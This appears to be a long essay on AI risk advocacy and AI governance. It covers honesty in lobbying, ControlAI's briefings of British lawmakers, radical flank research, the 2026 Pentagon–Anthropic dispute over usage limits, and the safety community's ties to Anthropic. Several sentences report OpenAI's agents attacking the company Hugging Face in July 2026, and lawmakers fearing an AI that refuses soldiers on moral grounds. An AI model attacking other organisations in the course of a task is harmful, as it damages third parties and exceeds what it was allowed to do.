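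The book's main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone dies. This is harder to disprove because it is conditional, and years in which nobody builds superintelligence can neither refute nor confirm it. An official therefore has to judge the claim by the arguments and by how reliable its supporters have been about smaller things.

An advocate can limit the damage by giving odds instead of dates, and by saying what she would expect to see first if she were right. Staying quiet about extinction doesn't avoid the problem, because if she spends three years talking only about hacking and then says everyone may die, the official will wonder why she didn't mention it earlier.

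### Christiano on integrity

Consequentialists judge an action only by its results. Hoffman observes in *Taking integrity literally* that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. The temptation is unusually strong in AI safety, because the harm from almost any lie to a senator looks small if everyone's life is at stake.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, tried to show that a consequentialist should resist bending principles to win favour. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he says that he chooses the action whose results he likes best, except that when he considers an action, he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it.

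For example, suppose a friend has told him a secret, and he could do some good by revealing it. He counts the benefit, then imagines that the friend had known all along that he would reveal it. The friend would probably not have told him. Losing that trust usually outweighs the benefit, so he keeps the secret.

This looks odd, because the friend has already spoken and nothing Christiano does now can change that. But people form their expectations of him from his past behaviour, his reputation, how similar people have treated them, their reasoning about what he would do, and what they can read in his face. Each of these is connected to how he makes decisions, so each gives him some reason to be trustworthy. He thinks that together they give him nearly as much reason as he would have if his choice could change the past.

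Christiano also argues that a deception can hurt the deceiver even if it is unlikely to be discovered, because people may punish it more heavily when they do discover it. They are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he is unlikely to get caught, and they see such cases so rarely that they learn more from each one. Suppose one deception has a 50% chance of discovery and does 1 unit of damage to the deceiver if discovered, while another has a 5% chance and does 10 units. The expected damage is 0.5 in both cases (0.5 × 1 and 0.05 × 10), so the deceiver gains nothing by hiding the deception better. Real punishments won't scale this neatly, and the argument doesn't cover a lie that is certain to stay secret, though Christiano thinks such lies are very rare.

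Integrity also saves effort. Two people who can predict each other can cooperate without spelling out every term, and neither has to decide each time whether to cheat.

The rule isn't absolute. Christiano says he would probably lie if even refusing to answer a question would give away a secret, and he gives promises great weight but doesn't consider them unbreakable. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the post, though he had become less willing to retaliate against people who wronged him and thought he had been partly mistaken to try to justify common decency purely by its results.

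That last doubt resembles an objection in *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*. We trust a person who hates lying more than one who avoids lies to protect her reputation, and we may be suspicious of integrity held only for its results. A senator could reasonably worry that an advocate who is honest because it gets results will stop being honest when she thinks the world is about to end. The remedy in the title is for consequentialists to sincerely adopt firm limits on what they will do.

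Under Christiano's rule, the advocate with half an hour should imagine that the senator knows she is the kind of person who would hide her biggest fear to get a meeting, and ask whether he would still have invited her. If he wanted an expert's honest opinion, he probably wouldn't have.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has tried something close to what Soares recommends and counted the results. In autumn 2024 it had no contacts in the British Parliament. Its staff wrote to lawmakers until they got an answer, offered a 45-minute briefing, and ended the briefing by asking the lawmaker to support a public statement. They had shown the statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff beforehand, and all of them said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

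By mid-May 2025, ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and one in three had signed. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says most of them had used chatbots only for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. She warns that lawmakers are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she counts only what they do afterwards, such as signing or introducing a colleague. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with lawmakers themselves and 14 with their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample.

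Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, brought the figures up to May 2026. One of them posts as lgonza.

| Date | Briefings | Supporters of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | One in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | More than 100 in total |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 in total, and 48.5% of those who had not already signed when they met ControlAI |

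At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 supporters must have signed without a meeting. Nearly half is still a high rate for a statement that insiders had said no one would sign.

According to the statement that lawmakers sign, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lawmakers can therefore sign it without saying that they believe this themselves. García Martínez chose this approach because she lacks the authority to make the claim alone. In meetings, she shows lawmakers the experts' 2023 statement and lets them read the list of names.

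The statement also asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which it says Britain had already promised. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and García Martínez says the briefings focused on this more as lawmakers came to understand the problem. So ControlAI spoke plainly about the danger from the start but introduced its preferred remedy gradually. Some supporters have since gone further than the statement. Former defence secretary Des Browne calls for a prohibition and warns that AI beyond human control "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026).

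García Martínez disagrees slightly with Soares about tone. She thinks that sounding sure is easy in Parliament and often makes people suspicious, and that visitors earn trust by admitting what they don't know. Soares says that by courage he means what people say, not how they say it, and that arrogance can backfire, so they may not disagree much. García Martínez is just as firm as Soares that advocates must not change their message to please a party, because lawmakers tell each other what they have heard.

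### Who agrees to a meeting

Advocates' reports on their own meetings are subject to selection bias. Lawmakers who think AI risk is nonsense are less likely to accept a briefing, and García Martínez doesn't say how many refused or ignored her. About 46 of the 650 MPs had signed by May 2026. Most of the other 604 had probably never had a briefing, so we can't assume they rejected the message. But we also can't infer how they would have reacted from the rate of one in two among people who chose to meet ControlAI.

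Soares's evidence has the same weakness. His endorsements come from people who agreed to read the book, and he can't share many details of his dinners. Advocates are also more likely to write up a strategy that worked. Someone who spoke bluntly to a senator and never got another meeting has little reason to post about it, and may not know what went wrong.

ControlAI offered everyone the same statement, so its figures can't show whether a milder one would have got more signatures, or whether lawmakers would have done less after signing it. It could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the next hundred lawmakers a version about cyberattacks, then comparing the two groups' signatures and their later speeches, questions and votes. Its YouGov poll found that 87% of Britons want developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, which shows that the policy is popular but not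 which argument for it works best.

lgonza and the other author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI signed up about 94 lawmakers a year, against 87 for a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union and about 45 for a recent climate campaign. The authors admit a conflict of interest, since ControlAI staff helped to found their group and ControlAI could comment on a draft. A signature also meant something different in each campaign. At most, the comparison suggests that briefing lawmakers one by one is efficient, whatever the briefer says.

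Other people's accounts help a little, because advocates didn't select them. Ahmed's Fortune article *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reports that politicians in London increasingly think it should. In Washington, a congressional subcommittee held a round table on AI in April 2026. The talk turned to fears of "destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. But the members also raised leaks of government data, sexual images, and the possibility that an AI would refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. Advocates may therefore be wrong to assume that every worried official is worried about extinction.

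Events have also made officials more willing to listen. García Martínez credits AI-generated sexual images and the visible pace of progress, as well as her own work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, and IAPP reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Nobody knows how much of this officials would have done if advocates had talked only about hacking.

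Signatures also do not guarantee new laws. ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Results in Britain may not carry over to the United States. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March, but lgonza says that only 18 members of Congress had attended in person.

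### Whether a blunt group helps a milder one

Perhaps a movement needs both radical and moderate advocates. If MIRI demands a worldwide halt, a group that asks for incident reports may look reasonable by comparison. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. It can also hurt the moderates, since the radicals may discredit the whole cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied the description of the second group. When that group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, so people identified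 with them more easily.

A radical agenda did not have the same effect. MIRI and ControlAI have radical aims but use conventional tactics, such as writing books and briefing lawmakers. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that their demands will make milder groups more popular.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests. In one experiment, with 485 people, the protests were about a British university cutting back on sustainable food, and a radical group raised support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 people, they were about fracking in the United States, and a radical group only lowered support for the radicals. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, also involving Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protest made people identify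 less with the movement. These findings can all be true, since radicals may lose support while some of it moves to the moderates, but total support won't necessarily rise.

All these participants were members of the public reading about protests, most of them disruptive. A senator's staff know the groups by name and have more reason to tell them apart. For advocates who seek meetings with officials, the studies mostly mean that they can't excuse their approach by assuming that radicals help moderates by saying what moderates won't, or that radicals hurt the moderates' chances.

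### A rule, and one briefing in three versions

An advocate can begin with whatever the official is most likely to act on, but if she has a larger fear, she should tell him so before he leaves and say whether she thinks her request would deal with it. To check that she is being fair to him, she can borrow an idea from Christiano and imagine the official later reading her notes for the meeting. She has gone too far if he would feel tricked, but not if he would only learn how she chose what to emphasise.

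In the example of the senator whose aide doesn't want to hear the word "extinction", suppose the advocate thinks there is a one in four chance that AI eventually kills everyone. She also worries about hacking, and she wants a licensing system but has come to ask for incident reports.

A candid advocate might tell an official, "Last summer OpenAI's agents broke into another company. I think firms should have to report incidents like that, and your bill could make them. But my biggest worry is that we lose control of these systems and they kill everyone. I think there's about a one in four chance of that. Plenty of people in my field would give a lower number, and some a higher one. Reports won't prevent it, and I'd want companies to need a licence. But reports would help you see whether it's getting closer."

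In the **selective** version, she describes the break-in and spends nearly the whole half-hour on who would file the reports, how quickly, and who would read them. Before she leaves, she says, "I have bigger worries about this technology that this bill doesn't deal with. I've written about them under my own name, and I'd be glad to go through them now or another time." If he asks what they are, she gives him the candid answer.

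This pitch to an official is deceptive: "A lot of people will come in here and talk about killer robots. I'm here about something that has already happened. Last summer OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and your bill would make firms report break-ins like that."

Every sentence in the deceptive version is true, but the senator will conclude that the advocate thinks the talk of killer robots is silly, and she chose her words to make him think so. She would be embarrassed if he read her planning notes. From the notes for the selective version, he would learn only that she wanted to spend the time on his bill, and she has already told him there is more.

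The selective version is good enough for a meeting about one clause of a bill. If the senator has asked her, as an expert, what the greatest dangers are, she owes him the candid version. In either case, she should tell the aide beforehand that she will lead with hacking and answer honestly if the senator asks how bad things could get. The aide may then cancel the half-hour meeting.

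## When a government demands that a company drop a limit

On February 24, 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on what the military could do with its models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The two sides have been in court since March. The litigation has made public emails, contract terms and memos that usually stay hidden in such disputes, and these are useful to anyone who may face a similar demand.

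### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 and seem to have liked it. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

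The military had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

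In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause into every AI contract, including those with Anthropic's rivals.

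Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, politely exchanged draft wording by email from December to March. The public argument was sharper. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on what democracies do with AI, and discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

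When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. that Friday. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the second that the country can't do without it.

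Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with a post forbidding anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close".

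### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

Unlike the president, who commands the armed forces, Amodei was not elected. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Congress and the courts already limit what those officials may do. If every supplier added its own limits, companies would in effect be writing military policy. A supplier could, for example, refuse to let its software help defend Taiwan, and people who like Anthropic's two limits might object to that.

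The government also fears that a restricted model could fail soldiers mid-operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports connected the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode made him worry that the company might make its software stop working. Government lawyers add that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware, as Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026).

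Anthropic answers that its limits come from what it knows about its own product. Claude makes mistakes, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people. Amodei also told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can buy location records from data brokers, and a model could turn millions of them into a file on each person. A promise to use Claude lawfully might not rule this out.

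The company also says it can't switch Claude off. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it or change it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they use it. The government offered Lin no evidence against this. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

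The argument from democracy is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that it may choose its own suppliers. But the argument gives little support to Hegseth's post, which barred contractors, such as a company that makes army boots, from using Claude even in their accounts departments. The government later conceded in court that contractors could use Claude for work that isn't for the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

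The fear that the company could interfere with a military operation is harder to dismiss. The offer to grant exceptions by telephone, if Michael describes it correctly, would have given Anthropic a say during a battle. But a supplier that can't see how the military uses its product, and can't turn it off, is unlikely to stop an operation. The same facts make the limits weaker than their supporters may think, because if the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

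### Two laws and two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and companies have to challenge each designation in a different court. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. The table compares the laws and the rulings.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
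| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | Anthropic lost on September 25, 2026 |

Lin first blocked the government's measures on March 26, while the case continued. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude.

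In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows it would have done the same anyway.

Hegseth and Michael had supplied much of the evidence themselves. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, which contained the government's whole rationale, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The military had accepted the two limits for two years while praising Claude. In the government's records, nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the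 argument became public.

The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin countered with one of the government's own filings, which said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. By that reasoning, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have protected the company. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it, and that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

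The D.C. Circuit read its statute more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways, which could deny the government a use it wants. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it has no kill switch, but Katsas replied that the military will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each of them.

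Katsas also deferred more to the government. He asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and he resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The different wording therefore explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about speech. Both agreed that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy. Lin thought the government had punished the company for it, while Katsas thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that Hegseth considered essential. They differed partly because Lin was reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond anything a contract dispute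 required, whereas Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion from military supply.

Katsas is probably right that Anthropic would have lost its contract no matter how quietly it refused. But his finding that speech played no part is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which lists the company's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, so she read it as covering only deceptive acts of the same kind. She thought Congress had not meant to punish a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

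The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider becomes a security risk by saying it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support. Their main complaint, according to MeriTalk, was that Hegseth announced the designation before his department produced the reasons for it. They also argued that no company can keep a promise about safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

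On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to do so because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was last updated in November.

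The surviving designation remains in place. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much more than the two limits described in Lin's ruling. Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely.

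### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's post. It accepted the phrase Anthropic had refused, which lets the military use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's published clauses were narrower than this sounds. Under them, the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but a defence secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy. For intelligence work, the clauses referred to existing surveillance law. They largely repeated the law, whereas Anthropic's limits would have applied even where the law allowed the use.

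OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed. It said it had other protections too, because it would run the models on its own cloud systems with its own safety software, and cleared employees would stay involved. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, he called the arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it.

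Critics pointed out that lawful surveillance can include buying Americans' data from brokers. Within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their deal against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The word "intentional" still leaves room for argument about data that an agency collects while looking for something else. The two sides also agreed that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic.

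The amendment can support either side of the argument about Anthropic. The Pentagon may have objected to Anthropic for arguing with it in public, rather than to a limit on surveillance, which would fit Lin's finding. Or it may have accepted OpenAI's wording because officials would still decide what the law allows, which is what Hegseth had wanted from the beginning. Either way, OpenAI got somewhat better text after public criticism, so Anthropic's refusal may have improved its rival's contract.

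### What refusal cost and gained

The table lists the main effects on Anthropic. It draws on Lin's ruling, the Clearinghouse, Freedom Bunker and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

| | What happened | How far the dispute explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | The Pentagon cancelled them, including the agreement worth up to $200 million | Fully |
| Other agencies | The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude | Fully, though Lin's order lifted the ban in March |
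| Business customers | More than 100 asked about the risk of dealing with Anthropic, and one partner switched models for a government job | Fully, but most of those who asked may have stayed |
| Revenue | Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business | Unclear, because this is the company's own estimate |
| Stock market listing | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record | Nobody knows what it would have raised without the dispute |
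| Share price | It fell from $97.17 to about $87 around the time of Michael's interview | Unclear, because the shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 the day before |

Anthropic had reasons to choose a high estimate of its losses, since it was asking judges to step in. It told Lin that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but that assumed the whole ban would stand, and the ban did not stand in full. Even so, the indirect losses were probably larger than the contract. Companies that sell to the Pentagon have to consider whether using Claude will cause trouble, and some will choose another model without saying why.

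The listing at least shows that a company can defy a president and still raise a lot of money. But Anthropic had a product that even the government wanted. In April its officials were discussing Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, with the White House, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it. According to Freedom Bunker, the military also used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. A company with an ordinary product could not expect such lenient treatment.

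The effect on Anthropic's reputation depended on the audience. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", which may have hurt the company among his supporters. But it gained support from people who disagree about much else. The Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, called the designation "plain old bullying". Claude also became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on the weekend after the ban, though Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising earlier that month may also have contributed.

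The refusal helped Anthropic's reputation more than it helped the public. It stopped the military from using Claude for two purposes, but the military could turn to other suppliers, which still face the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Anthropic's lawsuits produced one ruling that protects companies that criticise the government and another, from the D.C. Circuit, that makes it easier to exclude them. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next company will find it harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

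Refusing did not end the relationship either. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed Trump's accord on AI safety. A company can refuse one demand from someone in power and still work with them on things that don't require it to give anything up.

### The choices a company faces

A company should decide which limits it would lose a contract over before it signs one. If it waits for an ultimatum, it will have to choose under threat, with salespeople and investors weighing in. Anthropic had its two limits in its terms with the military from the start, and it was willing to trade away most of the others. A short list is easier to defend and makes it harder for officials to claim that the company wants to run the war.

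A company should also know why it holds each limit. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because models weren't reliable enough, so better models could one day remove that objection, and Anthropic could say which test results would change its mind. Better models wouldn't weaken the objection to mass surveillance, because they would be better at spying on people. An official who hears both limits described as "safety" may suspect that the technical reasons are a cover for political ones.

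Staff need to know which promises the company will keep even when doing so hurts it. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to drop a limit in the same week that it withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally, so outsiders could not have guessed from its reputation which of the two commitments it would keep.

The company should write its limits into the contract and define terms such as "mass surveillance". A contract can't force a government to keep buying, but it proves that officials once accepted the limit. The company should avoid offering exceptions case by case, because a fixed rule lets a commander know in advance what the software is for. Michael described a phone call that would have let Anthropic show flexibility, but he used it as evidence that the company wanted a role in operations.

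The contract could also address the fear of a shutdown. Anthropic could have promised never to disable an installed model, and to leave the current version in place for a year after any dispute. It would have given up little by doing so if, as it says, it can't reach those models anyway. This would not have fully satisfied Katsas, because he was also worried about future versions. The contract could require the military to test each new version before adopting it, as it already does.

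The alternative is to tie the limits to existing law, as OpenAI did. This keeps the customer and avoids a fight about who is in charge. It makes sense for a company that trusts the law and the officials who interpret it. But a company that thinks the law has fallen behind the technology, as Anthropic does about surveillance, would give up the protection it wanted.

Going public is riskier than it looks. In his memo, Michael treated Anthropic's statements to the press as a sign of hostility, and publicity makes backing down embarrassing for both sides. Lin's ruling protects a company that speaks out, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that the government can punish the refusal itself, even if the company keeps quiet. Going public also brought Anthropic allies and let people learn which uses the government was asking for.

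A company can reasonably publish its limits from the beginning, because outsiders rely on them, but keep the negotiation private as long as both sides are bargaining in good faith. Once officials threaten the company or misdescribe its terms, it has little left to protect by staying quiet. Its leaders should also write every message to staff as if a judge will read it. Government lawyers cited Amodei's leaked memo in court, although the memo can't have influenced the designation, which Hegseth signed a day before the memo appeared in the press.

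The last choice is when to leave. Amodei was right to offer to help the Pentagon replace Claude, because this answered the charge that he was trying to hold the military hostage. He might have done better to set a date for the replacement in January, when Hegseth made "any lawful use" a condition of every contract and the two positions became incompatible. An early exit would have made it harder for Hegseth to claim an emergency, and so reduced the risk that he would designate Anthropic. He could still have done so, because contractors would have gone on using Claude.

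A company should also leave if it learns that the customer has broken a limit. To find out, it needs something Anthropic lacked, such as a right to audit or a requirement that contractors report violations. It also has to be able to afford to leave. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic could survive losing it. A start-up whose only large customer was the government would probably have signed.

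## How safety communities should deal with the leading developer

Although Anthropic was the weaker party in its dealings with the Pentagon, it has more power than the people who research and campaign on AI risk. It employs many of them, its staff may soon fund many more, and it decides which outsiders get special access to its models. Even without any threat from the company, a researcher may go easy on it because his friends work there, and he may not notice that he is doing it.

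### How a community comes to depend on a company

For many people, the dependence starts with jobs. One safety researcher estimated in 2026 that Anthropic employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and concluded that the community hardly exists outside the company. Others called this an exaggeration, and nobody seems to have published a count. The claim looks wrong for advocacy and policy, where groups such as MIRI and ControlAI do their own work, but more plausible for technical research.

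A company can influence people it hasn't hired yet. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety* is a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Its writer suspects that many advocates quietly hope to work at Anthropic or another lab and so won't denounce it in public, but admits that this is a guess. It would be hard to confirm, because people who keep quiet for this reason rarely say so.

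Shares may soon matter more than salaries. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined stake of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That is about $44 million each, or about $17 million if the estimate includes the seven founders, who hold more than $20 billion apiece. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company is putting another 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that more than 60 current and former employees have also promised at least a tenth of their income to charity, and that the founders' pledges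 are voluntary and revocable.

Much of this money will probably go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their stock until spring. But a safety group that hopes for some of the money already has a reason to want the company's share price to stay high.

This could lead to capture even if no donor asks for a favour. Suppose a thousand employees each give to the groups whose work seems most sensible to them. Most of them joined Anthropic because its strategy seemed sensible, so a group that wants the company to halt will tend to get less than one that helps it test its models. But employees do disagree, and some may fund the company's critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for safety research. One writer who worries about capture would take it as evidence of capture if, within five years, money from Anthropic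 shares made up over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that wanted binding limits on developers grew more slowly than the rest. He would admit that he was wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry, and findings by these groups led to binding limits on Anthropic.

Researchers also need access to developers' models and findings, because some of the behaviour that worries them appears only in large models, and developers often publish their results late or not at all. A researcher working alone with a small model may spend a year finding out what a company already knew.

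Friendship is harder to measure. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, ran the field's largest funder before joining Anthropic. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* wrote that the conflicts of interest "literally could not run deeper", because many influential people in effective altruism have friends at AI companies and savings invested in them.

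Advocates also benefit from Anthropic's political spending. Axios reported that the company had supplied a quarter of the money raised by Public First Action by the end of June 2026. A campaigner who relies on that money to argue for AI regulation may hesitate to ask for rules that Anthropic opposes.

### The earlier friendship with OpenAI

The safety community has been this close to a developer before. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what a careless company might build. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly in the hope of gaining some say in how it handled safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

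That influence failed when it was most needed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two members with ties to the safety community, dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares at a high price, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and those two board members lost their seats. By the following summer the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI had left, and one of them had joined Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021.

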